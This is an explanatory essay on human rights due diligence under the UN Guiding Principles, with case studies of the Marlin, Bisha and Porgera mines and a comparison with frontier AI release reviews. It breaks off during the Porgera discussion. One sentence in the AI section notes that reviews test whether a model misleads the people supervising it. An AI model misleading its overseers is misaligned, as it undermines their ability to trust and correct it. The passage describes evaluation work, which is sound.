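# Human rights due diligence and the review of frontier AI model releases

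## What human rights due diligence is, and what a frontier release review is

Human rights due diligence is the ongoing process by which a company works out whose rights its business may harm, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports on the result. It is based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Companies that build the most capable AI models follow a different procedure when they decide whether a new model is ready for the public. It has its own tests and vocabulary, and it grew out of AI safety research and computer security rather than human rights practice.

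### Where the Guiding Principles came from

Human rights treaties bind states and generally put no direct legal obligation on companies, so a firm that poisons a river answers to national law, if it answers at all. In 2004 draft Norms on business and human rights went before the UN Commission on Human Rights but failed to win governments' support. The Commission asked instead for a special representative to move the debate on. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor whom then UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed to the post in July 2005, describes the work in *UN Guiding Principles*. He held 14 consultations on five continents and in June 2008 proposed a framework in three parts: states have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including business; companies have a responsibility to respect human rights; and victims need better access to remedy. The Human Rights Council,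 which had replaced the Commission, welcomed the framework and gave Ruggie three more years to turn it into something companies and governments could use. The Council endorsed the resulting Guiding Principles unanimously, according to Shift, a non-profit that helps companies put them into practice.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set a standard of conduct expected of every company, whatever its size or location, beyond what local law requires. They create no new obligations in international law. To "respect" human rights, a company should avoid infringing them and address the harm it is involved in, but it has no duty to promote rights or do good works. No court or agency enforces the Principles, and Human Rights Watch has objected that a company can publicly embrace them without changing anything.

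Ruggie's mandate also included developing methods for human rights impact assessments, but in 2006 he reported that he didn't have the time or resources to do this. The Principles therefore set out what an assessment should establish and leave the method open. Consultants, research institutes and companies have since developed their own methods, which is one reason assessments differ so much in whom they count and how they weigh their findings.

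*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) uses 89 questions and answers to explain the parts of the Guiding Principles that concern companies. Practitioners call it the Interpretive Guide. The UN human rights office produced it with Ruggie, and it explains more fully than the Principles what makes a harm severe and how a company can be involved in one.

### What a company should do

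Suppose a textile company plans a dye works on a river above a small town. It would begin with a policy that publicly commits it to respecting human rights. Its most senior managers would approve the policy, and its internal rules would put it into effect. These rules matter because incentives can undo the commitment. In an example from the United Nations guide, a construction firm that rewards its staff only for speed gives them a reason to harm the communities in its way.

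The company next assesses the possible harms. It finds out who lives along the river and who will work at the plant, which of their rights could be affected (water, health, safe working conditions) and how dyeing could damage them. Principle 18 of the United Nations text gives the purpose as understanding "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". It calls for meaningful consultation with the people who could be harmed. This matters for practical as well as moral reasons, because a company often doesn't learn what a harm would mean to people until it asks them. For example, a company might regard unfarmed land as easy to pay for or replace, while the indigenous community that owns it regards it as part of its culture and beliefs. Where direct consultation is impossible, the company should turn to credible independent sources, including human rights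 defenders.

The company must then act on what it has learned. In a large firm, the team that assesses harm is usually separate from the departments that make the decisions, so Principle 19 calls for clearly assigned responsibility and a matching budget. At the dye works, the engineers who run the plant would share responsibility for the effluent with whoever wrote the study. The company also tracks whether its measures work, using both figures and the testimony of the people affected, because figures alone can mislead. A fall in reported safety breaches may mean that there are fewer breaches, or that workers distrust the reporting system or are afraid to use it.

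A company whose operations carry a risk of severe harm should then report formally, with enough detail for an outsider to judge whether its response was adequate. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. Remedy can be an apology, restitution, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Affected people can seek it outside court through a grievance mechanism, a channel for complaints to the company. Under Principle 31, a company's own mechanism should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights, a source of learning, and built on dialogue with the people it serves.

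The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, divides much the same work into six steps (OECD, 2018): embed responsible conduct in policies and management systems; identify and assess harm; stop, prevent or mitigate it; track the results; communicate; and provide for remedy or cooperate in it. The OECD also published guidance for AI in 2026.

A human rights impact assessment is one study within this process, usually of a single site, product or country. A company that commissions a study but does not act on it has done virtually no due diligence. Under Principle 18, a company should assess its impacts before a new activity or relationship, before major decisions such as entering a market, launching a product or changing a policy, when conditions around it change, and periodically throughout. The United Nations guide adds that a company's risks can change when people start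 to use a long-standing product for purposes it was not designed for. A company launching a product is therefore expected to assess its impacts beforehand and again as the product's uses become clear.

### Risk to whom, and the rightsholder

In ordinary commerce, due diligence protects the firm that carries it out, as when a buyer checks a target company for hidden debts or pending lawsuits. In human rights work, "risk" means the harm a company may do to other people, and the OECD calls this an "outward-facing" approach. If a dye factory contaminates the wells of a few hundred people who have no lawyer or newspaper, the company faces very little risk even though the townspeople face a great deal. The two kinds of risk increasingly overlap, however, because abuse tends to lead to lawsuits and lost reputation. A company may build human rights into its existing risk management, provided that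 the system covers more than the risks to the company itself.

A rightsholder is a person whose human rights a company's activity may affect, whether or not that person is a customer or user. The term is narrower than "stakeholder", which can include investors and trade associations, but it covers more people than most companies initially consider. Rightsholders include employees and users, as well as the neighbours of a plant, the workers of other firms in the supply chain and the people who take part in product trials, all of whom appear in the United Nations guide. The term is this broad because an adverse impact occurs when an action removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a human right, even if that person has no contract with the company, has bought nothing from it and has no account. If a company lends vehicles to security forces, and the soldiers drive them to nearby villages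 and commit atrocities, the villagers are rightsholders even if no employee has ever met them.

The same decision can also affect people within one group differently. A new shift pattern may suit most of a factory's workforce but cause hardship for women with children to look after, or for workers whose religious practice it interrupts. The United Nations Principles call for special attention to people at heightened risk of becoming vulnerable or marginalised, such as children, migrant workers and ethnic minorities. An assessor who reports only the average effect on "workers" or "the community" will miss the effects on these people.

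### Severity

Under Principle 24 of the United Nations Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make irreparable. International human rights law has no hierarchy of rights, so the company cannot rank harms simply by which right is at stake. It has to consider the effects on people. Under the commentary on Principle 14, severity depends on an impact's "scale, scope and irremediable character".

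Scale is how grave the harm is for each person affected. A cook who loses her sight when a boiler bursts suffers a harm of greater scale than one who scalds a finger. Scope is how many people the harm affects, including those whom delayed effects will reach later. Contaminated flour has a larger scope if it goes into a whole city's bread than if it sickens one household. Remediability is how far affected people can be restored to a position equivalent to the one they had before. An employer can repay withheld wages with interest but cannot restore a crushed hand. Under the United Nations guide, money counts only to the extent that it can bring about that kind of restoration. A harm that is easy to repair at first can also become impossible to repair later. For example, a worker who loses a job unfairly may have moved away to find another by the time the employer offers the old one back.

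An impact can be severe on one factor alone. A single killing is severe even though its scope is one person. In practice the three factors tend to occur together, because graver and wider harms are usually harder to undo. Severity is also relative, because a company ranks each impact against the others it has identified. The ranking therefore depends on how well the company searched, since it leaves out any harm that nobody found. Neither UN text gives numerical scales for the three factors, but consultancies have since built them.

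The United Nations guide departs from the way companies usually think about risk. An engineer would normally multiply the likelihood of an accident by the damage it would do. By that method, a dam with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and killing 100 people scores 0.1 expected deaths, and ranks below a machine that will probably kill one worker over the same period. Under the guide, a low probability alone is no reason to give lower priority to preventing a severe human rights harm. Likelihood is secondary, though it can help a company decide which potential harms to address first. Practitioners call the priority of an impact, judged by severity and likelihood together, its salience. The guide does not specify how to weigh the two against each other. It sets no probability below which a company can disregard a severe harm, and an imaginative assessor can link almost any activity to a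 terrible outcome.

The other rule is that a company cannot offset harm to human rights in one place by doing good in another. A dye works that pollutes the water is still responsible for that harm if it builds a school. For similar reasons, a company may not simply compare the cost of preventing a harm with the cost of being held to account for it. The rule removes a familiar defence of new technology, that its benefits to millions outweigh the injuries to a few. It does not forbid the technology, but the people injured still have a claim, however large the benefits to others.

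### Cause, contribute, directly linked

What a company owes the people it harms depends on how it is involved in the harm. The United Nations Principles set out three forms of involvement, and the United Nations guide illustrates each.

A factory that exposes its workers to hazardous conditions without proper safety equipment causes harm. It should stop and remedy the harm already done. A clothing brand contributes to harm if it changes an order at the last minute without changing the deadline or price, and so pushes its supplier into breaking labour standards. The brand should end its own contribution and take part in the remedy. It should also use its leverage, meaning its power to change the conduct of whoever is causing the harm, to reduce any remaining harm.

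A retailer is directly linked to harm when its supplier breaches their contract by passing embroidery to children working at home. The harm is connected to the retailer's product through a business relationship, although the retailer neither caused nor contributed to the child labour. The retailer has a duty to use its leverage over the supplier. It has no duty to provide remedy, though it may choose to. If it has too little leverage, it should seek more, for instance by offering incentives or joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how leaving would affect the people concerned. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the retailer needs to see a change.

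The distinction between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it matters a great deal to the victim, because a company that is only directly linked has no duty to remedy the harm. The distinction is hard to draw when the harm comes from somebody else's use of a product. The guide lists an internet company that hands over user data to a government, which then tracks down dissidents, as an example of alleged contribution, and medical scans that clinics use to screen for female foetuses as an example of direct linkage. In both cases another party uses a product or service to do harm, and the guide does not explain why it treats them differently. The reason is presumably that the internet company actively hands over the data, but a lawyer could argue a closer case either way.

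The company is also the first to judge whether it caused or contributed to a harm, because the duty of remedy in Principle 22 applies when the company itself recognises that it did. The company has an interest in not paying, and its judgment stands unless a court, a regulator or public pressure overturns it.

### What happens before a frontier model's release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Companies that build them include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same model may answer medical questions, write software and operate a computer for a user, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. In a release review, the developer tests the model and decides whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards.

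Much of the review consists of testing the model for dangerous capabilities, often with help from outside specialists. Staff may ask the model about handling pathogens, have it try to break into a practice computer network, or compare novices' progress on a laboratory plan with and without its help. Other tests examine the model's behaviour, such as whether it misleads the people supervising it. The developer then compares the results with the capability thresholds in its safety framework, the policy that governs these decisions. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A typical one is the ability to give a person with modest scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests,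 run separate filters over conversations, reserve some abilities for vetted customers, and guard the model's files more closely against theft. When it releases the model, it publishes a system card, a document that reports the evaluations and safeguards.

System cards often cover more ordinary harms too, such as bias and risks to children, but the thresholds are mostly about catastrophe, which some laws and company policies define by a number of deaths or a monetary amount of damage. The choice of these subjects reflects a judgement of severity based largely on scale and scope. That choice may well be right, but release reviews measure what a model can do, and an ability is dangerous only because of what it can do to people. For example, testers can score a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack without identifying the hospital patients whose treatment the attack would interrupt. They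 don't have to ask those patients what most needs protecting, or work out what anyone would owe them afterwards. This leaves open who decides whose interests the tests protect.

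## The Marlin and Bisha mines: deciding who is affected, and hearing them

Companies began commissioning human rights assessments almost a decade before the UN endorsed the Guiding Principles. One of the earliest concerned Tangguh, a natural gas project BP planned on Bintuni Bay in Indonesian Papua. In 2002 BP hired two former US State Department officials, Gare Smith and Bennett Freeman, to study the project before construction began, when it could still change its plans. Security was a particular concern because Indonesian soldiers had a record of abuses in Papua, and a large foreign plant could draw more of them into the area. BP published the main conclusions but not the full study. It later recruited guards from nearby villages to rely less on soldiers.

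The assessments of two other projects, the Marlin mine in Guatemala and the Bisha mine in Eritrea, came after the mines had opened and the accusations had started. In both cases the company paid outside consultants to do the work, and Lloyd Lipsett, a human rights lawyer, was on both teams. Yet the two studies differ a great deal in what a reader can learn from them, mostly because of early decisions about whom to count as affected and how to reach them.

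An assessor starts by listing everything the project does and the people each activity affects. The next steps, in rough order, are to look for people missing from the list, decide who can legitimately speak for each group, and check whether people can talk without risking punishment.

### Who asked for the studies

Marlin was a gold and silver mine in Guatemala's western highlands. It lay across the municipalities of San Miguel Ixtahuacán, which is mainly Mam Maya, and Sipacapa, home of the Sipakapense Maya, who have their own language and culture. The Canadian company Goldcorp acquired the mine in late 2006 by merging with its previous owner, and ran it through a subsidiary, Montana Exploradora. In 2005, before the merger, public security forces had killed one person at a blockade of the mine's equipment, and an off-duty mine guard had murdered a local resident.

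A group of Goldcorp's investors asked for the assessment. *Human Rights Assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine* (Joyce, Cabrera and colleagues, 2010) lists them as Ethical Funds, two Swedish national pension funds, the staff pension fund of a Canadian public service union, and SHARE, which advises investors. Representatives of the group visited Guatemala in early 2008, and in March Goldcorp agreed to pay for an independent study. A steering committee oversaw it, with one member each from the investors, Goldcorp and Guatemalan civil society. The agreement reserved no seat for the two municipalities. In October 2008 the committee chose On Common Ground, a consultancy in Vancouver, to carry out the study. Goldcorp had no right to edit the report, and the parties amended their agreement to make clear that the purpose was to improve the company's respect for human rights, not its ability to operate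 profitably.

Bisha is a gold, copper and zinc mine about 150 kilometres west of Asmara, the Eritrean capital. At the time of the assessment, Nevsun Resources, another Vancouver company, owned 60 per cent of it and Eritrea's state mining company, ENAMCO, owned the rest. Eritrean law requires 18 months of national service, but the state has kept many people in service for years with no release date. Critics alleged that Segen, a state-owned construction company working at Bisha, had used these conscripts as forced labour. Human Rights Watch (2013) reported that Segen left the project at one point, but that Nevsun brought it back after the government objected. It warned other mining firms that it might be too late to address such risks once a problem arose.

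Nevsun commissioned its assessment in July 2013. Todd Romaine, its vice-president for corporate social responsibility, told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that the assessment was the company's own idea and that the Eritrean government had cooperated fully, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. That cooperation made the visits possible, but it also meant that the assessors depended on the government whose conscription system was the main subject of the allegations.

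### Listing the activities and the people they touch

A mine affects people through its roads, power lines, land purchases, guards and contractors as well as through the pit. At Marlin, Joyce and colleagues defined the area of the assessment in three rings: four neighboring communities that had sold land to the mine, then the other adjacent and downstream communities, then the two municipalities as a whole. They gave priority to people who lived close to the mine or its facilities and to those whose dealings with the company directly affected their rights, such as employees. They left out most suppliers and customers but added new groups as they learned of them.

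The dispute over the power line shows why the list has to be this wide, since an assessor who looked only at the pit and its workforce would have missed it. From mid-2007, residents of the village of Agel complained about the agreements that allowed the line to cross their land. Montana obtained injunctions against four landowners, but these did not settle the complaints. Nearly a year later, one of the complainants short-circuited the line. Many local women supported her, partly because they wanted the company to deal with cracks in their houses, and eight women faced criminal charges.

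The list also needs a time period. Joyce and colleagues covered the period from the arrival of the mine's previous owner to the years after closure. At Bisha, construction began in 2008 and gold production in 2011, and the forced labour allegations largely concerned the construction years. LKL International Consulting worked on its *Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Bisha Mine in Eritrea* (2014) between July 2013 and January 2014. It decided not to "confirm or deny past allegations", on the grounds that past events are hard to establish and that it could not verify some of the claims. It concentrated on improving the channels for complaints.

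Complaint channels were worth improving, but they did not answer the main question about the mine. Past events can sometimes still be investigated. At Marlin, Joyce and colleagues found reasonable evidence that in 2006 Montana had retaliated against employees who tried to form a union, in some cases by dismissing them, and concluded that the company had infringed those workers' rights. They left the question open where the evidence was too thin, as with certain other dismissals. The Bisha team could have assessed the construction period in the same way, claim by claim. An assessment that doesn't examine past events can't establish whether the company owes anyone remedy.

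### Finding the people missing from the list

Between November 2008 and June 2009, the Marlin team conducted 189 individual interviews, nine group interviews with 84 participants, ten focus groups with 95 participants and eight informal discussions. They also reviewed more than 700 documents. These are large numbers for a study of this kind, but the mix of participants matters as much as the total. Joyce and colleagues placed each person in only one category. They counted 90 current or former local workers, 25 contractors and 29 people who worked for the mine's charitable foundation or took part in its programmes, but only nine land sellers and members of relocated families, although the company had bought more than 600 parcels of land from hundreds of holders. Some of the workers had presumably sold land too, but people with a current or past economic tie to the mine were still much easier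 to find than people who had sold their fields and received nothing further.

The "vulnerable groups" category combined women, older people and the young, and contained 21 people. Women also appeared in other categories, but because each person had only one label, it is hard to tell whose experience the study captured. One finding was that Montana had no procedure to ensure that women consented when their households sold land or moved. A woman in that position might never have met a company negotiator, and a list of land sellers would probably have shown only her husband's name.

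A company can also overlook a whole people by treating them as part of a larger group. Joyce and colleagues found that Montana had failed to recognise the Sipakapense as distinct from the Mam, and they called this a significant failure to respect indigenous rights. Before buying land, the company had not studied how people in Sipacapa owned or shared it, so it assumed that plots there belonged to individuals. The assessors tried to avoid the same mistake, and warned against assuming that what the Mam had told them also held for the Sipakapense.

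At Bisha, the people left out of the assessment were harder to reach. LKL International Consulting formally interviewed 44 people during a nine-day visit in October 2013 and 36 during a second visit in January 2014, some of them for the second time. They were officials, business partners, managers, contractors, traditional leaders, union representatives, and current employees of the mine and of Segen. The list does not include former workers who had left Eritrea, though anyone who had worked at the mine as a conscript and then fled could have described the construction years and was out of the government's immediate reach. The researchers examined outside reports about the mine, but they could not question the people behind those reports as they questioned Segen's managers.

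They did check the current workforce. Segen's workers said they had completed their national service, and spot checks of personnel files found discharge papers. The mine's operator had introduced screening in 2009 and had written a ban on conscripts into its main contracts. This is reasonable evidence about the workers on site in late 2013, but it reveals very little about who had been there four years earlier, because conscripts who had since left would not be in the sample.

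### Who speaks for a community

The Marlin team originally planned to let communities help design and oversee the study, but the plan failed within months. The team had intended to look for a local partner organisation and to present the study to community authorities, who would decide whether and how to take part.

In October 2008, before the fieldwork started, the campaign group Rights Action attacked the study in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished as *Goldcorp Inc’s Pre-determined Human Rights Impact Assessment to proceed in Guatemala*. The group argued that nobody had consulted the communities about the assessment and that Goldcorp would go on mining while it was under way. It expected the consultants' work to legitimise the mine. The people of Sipacapa had a further reason for distrust. They had rejected the mine in their own consultation in June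 2005, and may reasonably have seen little point in interviews about how it could be better run.

The assessors spent more than 80 days in the two municipalities, most of them in early 2009, while a national debate about a new mining law grew more heated. People came to treat the study as a proxy for that debate. Meetings with community authorities increasingly led to conflict and threats of violence, and the team feared it was putting participants at risk. Leaders of some of the organisations most critical of the mine spoke with the team at first, then declined to take part and encouraged others to do the same.

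In May 2009 the steering committee accepted that a full impact assessment was not possible. It removed the word "impact" from the study's name and dropped the planned peer review. The team then relied on leaders in San Miguel who were willing to invite a wide range of people to interviews, which gave those leaders influence over whom the team met. No one offered the same help in Sipacapa, and only 35 of the 213 local participants came from there, about ten of whom were mine employees.

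Joyce and colleagues acknowledged that the views of the Sipakapense and of local critics could not "be considered to have been included fully", and that the gap was worst on consultation and land, the subjects on which those groups had the most to say. They also noted that only a small percentage of the nearly 350 people they talked to wanted the mine closed. That figure doesn't measure local opinion, because the people most likely to want closure had stayed away. A refusal to take part is evidence of how people regard a project, and an assessor who simply interviews someone else in their place loses that evidence.

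Even people with a clear mandate may stop representing those who gave it. The mayors of both municipalities had joined a legal complaint about the mine. *Cierre fraudulento de la mina “Marlin”* (Loarca, 2026) says that a family of local politicians, including the mayor of Sipacapa at the time, helped to bring the complaint. It says that after negotiating with the company, they went to a hearing in October 2010 and opposed the protective measures the complaint had won, and that the communities continued the case without them. Carlos Loarca was the consultant who researched the complaint, so he has a side in the dispute. An assessor who had treated the mayor's consent as Sipacapa's would have been wrong by the end of that year. It is safer to ask several bodies (elected officials, traditional authorities, women's groups, open assemblies), record where they disagree, and go back to them later.

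The Bisha researchers had fewer independent bodies to consult. Eritrea has a single legal party, and it is hard to know how freely a village leader or union official there can depart from the government's position. The leaders' knowledge was also limited. When asked about the environment, those near the mine mentioned dust and noise from the road, while experts inside and outside the company considered water the leading long-term risk. An assessor therefore needs technical work as well as interviews with representatives, to find harms that the community has not yet noticed.

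### Whether people can speak safely

Everyone who took part in the Marlin study asked for complete anonymity. The assessors coded the interviews, did not cite individual ones in the report, and left out information whenever a source asked them to. Even so, interviewees said that local employees were reluctant to speak because they might lose their jobs, and mine managers had helped to arrange the group interviews with staff. The team dropped a wider check of its findings with the communities because of the tension around the mine. This was probably right, but it meant that the people affected could not comment on the recommendations before publication.

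At Bisha the danger came from the state, which owned 40 per cent of the mine, owned Segen and ran the conscription system. LKL International Consulting held most interviews in private and had rules to protect those who spoke. However, it gave its detailed worksheets on each issue, which included information from the interviews, to both Nevsun and the state company ENAMCO. The consultants wrote that they had prepared the report to protect identities, but workers have less reason to rely on such a promise when a state company will receive the results.

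A UN commission of inquiry that reported on Eritrea in June 2015 interviewed Eritreans abroad instead, because the government would not let it in. One, quoted by the NATO Association of Canada, described surveillance so pervasive that "I am afraid that people can read my thoughts". Engineering News' *Internal audit under way at Nevsun as report alleges forced Eritrean labour* recounts another witness's testimony that soldiers raped and tortured her, then released her and apologised when she showed an identity card with Nevsun's name on it. People who have fled a government may be more hostile to it than those who stayed, and their knowledge may be out of date, but these exiles had much less reason to fear the interview itself.

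An interview is informative only to the extent that people in different situations would answer differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a given worker is a conscript. Suppose also that free workers always say they are free, and that frightened conscripts say the same nine times out of ten. After hearing "I have been discharged", the assessor should lower the estimate only to about 28 per cent (0.27 divided by 0.97). If conscripts could speak safely and gave that answer only one time in ten, the assessor should lower it to about 4 per cent. Interviewing additional frightened workers does not solve the problem, because they all have the same reason to say they are free.

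The workers at Bisha may have told the truth, but their answers could not settle the matter either way. An assessor in this position can look for people who have left the country, compare payrolls and camp records with independent evidence, and keep interview notes away from anyone who could punish the people interviewed. If none of that is possible, the assessor should report that the question remains open.

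In August 2015 the consultancy completed an audit under the same title, *Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Bisha Mine in Eritrea* (2015), which Nevsun and ENAMCO commissioned together. One of its authors said he had seen no evidence of conscripts at the mine from 2013 onwards, and that the UN allegations concerned the earlier construction phase. Both statements may be true, but Nevsun could now cite an independent audit that found no forced labour, even though the audit did not cover the years in dispute.

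### What the Marlin team found

The committee had told the Marlin assessors to use a checklist from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, a national human rights body. The assessors answered 243 of its questions, marking each green if every indicator showed compliance, red if none did, and yellow otherwise. They marked 217 yellow. This result gives a manager almost no idea where to start, and most of the report's useful content comes from the assessors' own analysis.

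That analysis covered seven subjects chosen from the concerns people had raised. Joyce and colleagues found an "infringement" when the company's actions had demonstrably made someone's situation worse, and a "failure to respect" when its inaction had done so or could do so. The second category let them judge the company's conduct even when nobody had collected the data to measure the harm.

Consultation fell into the second category. An International Labour Organization convention that Guatemala ratified in 1996 requires the state to consult indigenous peoples about projects on their land. Montana had held many meetings of its own, but without the government involvement or independent oversight that the convention calls for. The company had paid a consistent, above-market price for land. It had also persuaded people to sell by promising jobs, contracts and social projects, and its failure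 to keep some of those promises was an infringement. The team found a pattern of allegations that the company had pressured people to sell, but could not verify them.

The team found no evidence that the mine had infringed the right to water, though it criticised gaps in the monitoring. Studies had not proved that the mine had cracked the houses, but they had ruled out every other reasonable explanation. The company's planning was weakest on closure, for which it had set aside too little money.

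The most common concern was conflict, raised by 53 per cent of people. The company created a formal grievance mechanism in 2007, which had received three complaints by the time of the study. By the end of 2009, at least 15 local people were facing criminal charges or had stood trial in cases connected with the mine. People did not trust the company to judge complaints against itself, and disputes went unanswered until they turned into blockades.

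The team marked some recommendations for immediate action. Goldcorp should halt land purchases, exploration and mine expansion until the state took part in consultation and the communities had reached agreements on future purchases. It should stop registering land through a legal procedure that could extinguish collective ownership. It should also repair or pay for the cracked houses, guarantee the full cost of closing the mine, support a workers' association free of management control, and redesign the grievance mechanism so that outside parties make the final decisions.

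### What Goldcorp and the Guatemalan state did next

Goldcorp had promised a public response and an action plan. In May 2010, the month of the report, it rejected a shareholder resolution calling for the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples at its projects (Mines and Communities, 2010, *Goldcorp fights off calls for indigenous consent*). This standard goes further than consultation because it lets a community say no to a project. The company published progress updates in October 2010 and April 2011, and later described itself as diligent in carrying out the recommendations (Goldcorp, 2012).

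When the mine closed in 2017, civil society groups counted 24 of 42 recommendations as complete, according to CNCA (2023), a Canadian coalition that campaigns for corporate accountability. A community group alleged in 2017 that 500 families had cracked homes and that ten springs had disappeared. These claims come from opponents of the mine. But the houses had been on the list for immediate action seven years earlier, and the company could have responded easily if it had repaired them and published the results.

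In December 2007, thirteen Sipakapense communities separately petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a regional body that hears complaints against states. They argued that Guatemala's government had authorised the mine without consulting them and had ignored their own vote. On 20 May 2010 the Commission asked Guatemala to suspend the mine while it considered the case, and to protect 18 communities from contamination. It relied partly on a health study. People near the mine had more mercury, copper, arsenic and zinc in their urine, and more lead in their blood, than people seven kilometres away, according to MiningWatch Canada's *OAS Human Rights Commission Urges Suspension of Mining Activity*. This comparison cannot show that the mine caused the difference. The Marlin assessors had found no apparent rise in illness but had too little health data to be sure.

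The government said in June 2010 that it would comply. Loarca records that the mining ministry decided in July 2011 not to suspend operations. Later that year the Commission withdrew its request for suspension and asked the state to make sure that mining did not contaminate the communities' water. In 2014 the Commission agreed to hear most of the complaint, according to Legal Cultures of the Subsoil's *IACHR petition and precautionary measures regarding Marlin Mine authorization and Mayan communities*. In February 2020 the company reported that it was working on 13 drinking water projects.

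The case was still open in July 2026. Loarca reports that when a government commission visited the 18 communities, people complained that they had to pay or work without wages for access to the water projects, and that dozens of families had received nothing. He also describes a recent ground collapse near one village in Sipacapa, which residents blamed on unfilled tunnels. The abandoned workings include La Hamaca, one of the expansions that the 2010 assessors had told Goldcorp to put on hold until the state had consulted the communities.

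### Nevsun v. Araya

On 20 November 2014, seven months after Nevsun published its assessment of the Bisha mine, three Eritreans sued the company in British Columbia. They said that the state had conscripted them and forced them to work at the mine, and that they had suffered violence and degrading treatment there. Their claims covered 2008 to 2012, the period that the assessors had chosen not to judge.

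Nevsun asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial. It argued that Canadian judges could not rule on the acts of a foreign government, and that workers could not sue a company for breaches of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. In February 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected both arguments, the second by five votes to four. It held that the claims were not clearly bound to fail, so the workers could try to prove them at trial. It did not decide whether the abuse had happened or whether Nevsun was responsible.

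Nevsun, which a Chinese mining company had bought in 2018, settled with the workers before trial, later in 2020, on confidential terms. The workers could bring their claims because they had left Eritrea and could speak to a court that its government did not control. But no judge heard the evidence, and neither the 2014 assessment nor the 2015 audit had determined whether conscripts helped to build the mine.

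## The Porgera mine: compensation for women assaulted by mine guards

Barrick Gold, also a Canadian company, did more than Nevsun to address abuses at its mine. It acknowledged that staff at its Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea had sexually assaulted local women, and in 2012 it opened a programme to compensate the women. Few companies had tried to remedy such serious abuse themselves since the UN endorsed the Guiding Principles, and both critics and defenders of the programme have judged it against those principles.

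### The assaults and Barrick's response

The mine opened in 1989 in the highlands of Enga Province. Barrick acquired 95 per cent of the mine in 2006, when it took over the mining company Placer Dome. The mine had displaced villages and reduced farmland, while by some estimates the local population grew from about 9,000 in 1990 to 50,000 in 2010. Many people who had neither a garden nor a job searched for gold in the waste dumps, which guards patrolled.

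Human rights clinics at the Columbia and Harvard law schools had investigated the mine since 2006. *Righting Wrongs?* (2015), by Sarah Knuckey and Tyler Giannini, who direct the clinics, describes a pattern that many women reported. Guards, sometimes five or more together, caught a woman on or near mine property, threatened or beat her, and raped her. Many of the women told nobody. They feared reprisals if they went to the police, and at home they feared violence, rejection and demands that their families return the bride price.

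Barrick had early warnings. In November 2005, before the takeover, a local group called the Akali Tange Association wrote that Barrick would inherit liability for killings at the mine. In 2006 the group said publicly that it had evidence of rapes by guards. Barrick did not open its own investigation until 2010. Human Rights Watch published *Gold's Costly Dividend*, its account of rapes and beatings, in February 2011, and Barrick responded that its own findings were "disturbing".

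Fourteen people implicated in Barrick's investigation lost their jobs, eight of them shortly beforehand for other policy breaches. The company gave the police 30 witness statements, and the police arrested four people. By late 2015 Knuckey and Giannini knew of no convictions. Barrick also began tracking its guards' movements and gave them more training. Interviews with local women and with guards suggested that this had made the area safer, although the clinics still heard some reports of recent rapes, which they could not verify.

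### How a woman made a claim

Barrick named the programme *Olgeta Meri Igat Raits*, which means "All Women Have Rights" in Tok Pisin. The Porgera Joint Venture, the business that runs the mine, says it consulted experts abroad, in Papua New Guinea and in the Porgera region for 18 months. Barrick set up an association to oversee the programme. According to EnviroSociety's *Olgeta Meri Igat Raits?* (2016), its heads were Ume Wainetti, who led the national committee on family and sexual violence, and Dame Carol Kidu, who was responsible for much of the country's legislation on women's rights. Cardno, an Australian contractor, handled the claims.

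A woman could claim if a current or former employee of the mine had sexually assaulted her between 1990 and the end of 2010. Staff considered assaults outside those dates case by case. The programme did not cover other beatings, shootings or killings, although residents had accused the guards of all three.

An officer took the woman's statement and made a first assessment. The officer presumed that the claim was genuine if the police, or a former national ombudsman whom Barrick had engaged, had already investigated the assault. Otherwise the officer considered how she had first reported it, whether her account was consistent, and whether anything supported it. Officers did not have to apply the standard of proof of a civil or criminal court, which many women who had never told anyone about the assault could not have met. John Numapo, a former chief magistrate of Papua New Guinea, then decided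 the claim as the programme's "Independent Expert". Thirty-one women appealed against a refusal and 19 won, which suggests that the first decisions were not very reliable.

By June 2015 the programme had received 253 claims and found 137 eligible, according to figures that Barrick gave Knuckey and Giannini. Of the eligible claimants, 119 accepted a package and 11 withdrew to negotiate separately. The remaining claims lapsed, for example because the woman had died.

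### What she received

Barrick reported that the average package was worth 23,630 kina, then about US$9,250. The agreements called the largest part, 15,000 kina, a business grant, but the programme paid it into the woman's bank account to spend as she liked. The rest usually covered medical care, counselling, a short business course and three years of school fees for her children. A woman without children generally received about 5,000 kina more in cash. Barrick reported that no package was worth less than 23,040 kina, but Knuckey and Giannini saw signed agreements for as little as 20,180 kina and could not determine which record was wrong.

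The earliest offers caused great distress. Women understood them to consist of chickens, second-hand clothes and similar goods for starting a small business. One woman explained that by local custom nobody gives clothes to make up for spoiling another person's life. By 2014 the programme had stopped offering such goods.

Barrick had considered whether to pay cash at all. Some of the people it consulted warned that relatives would take the money by force. The company decided to let women choose cash because it believed the programme should let them determine their own future. This choice was defensible, but the women also needed protection. In July 2015, some women told the clinics that husbands and relatives had threatened or beaten them and taken some or all of the money. Some families had learned of the rape only when they found out about the payment. Knuckey and Giannini argue that staff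 should have planned each payment with the woman herself, who might have preferred instalments, a delay, or help to move away.

### What she signed away

To receive a package, a woman had to give up any civil claim that related "in any way" to the sexual violence. The waiver protected Barrick, the joint venture and the association in every country, including Canada. An early version seemed to cover criminal cases too, until Barrick amended it in June 2013.

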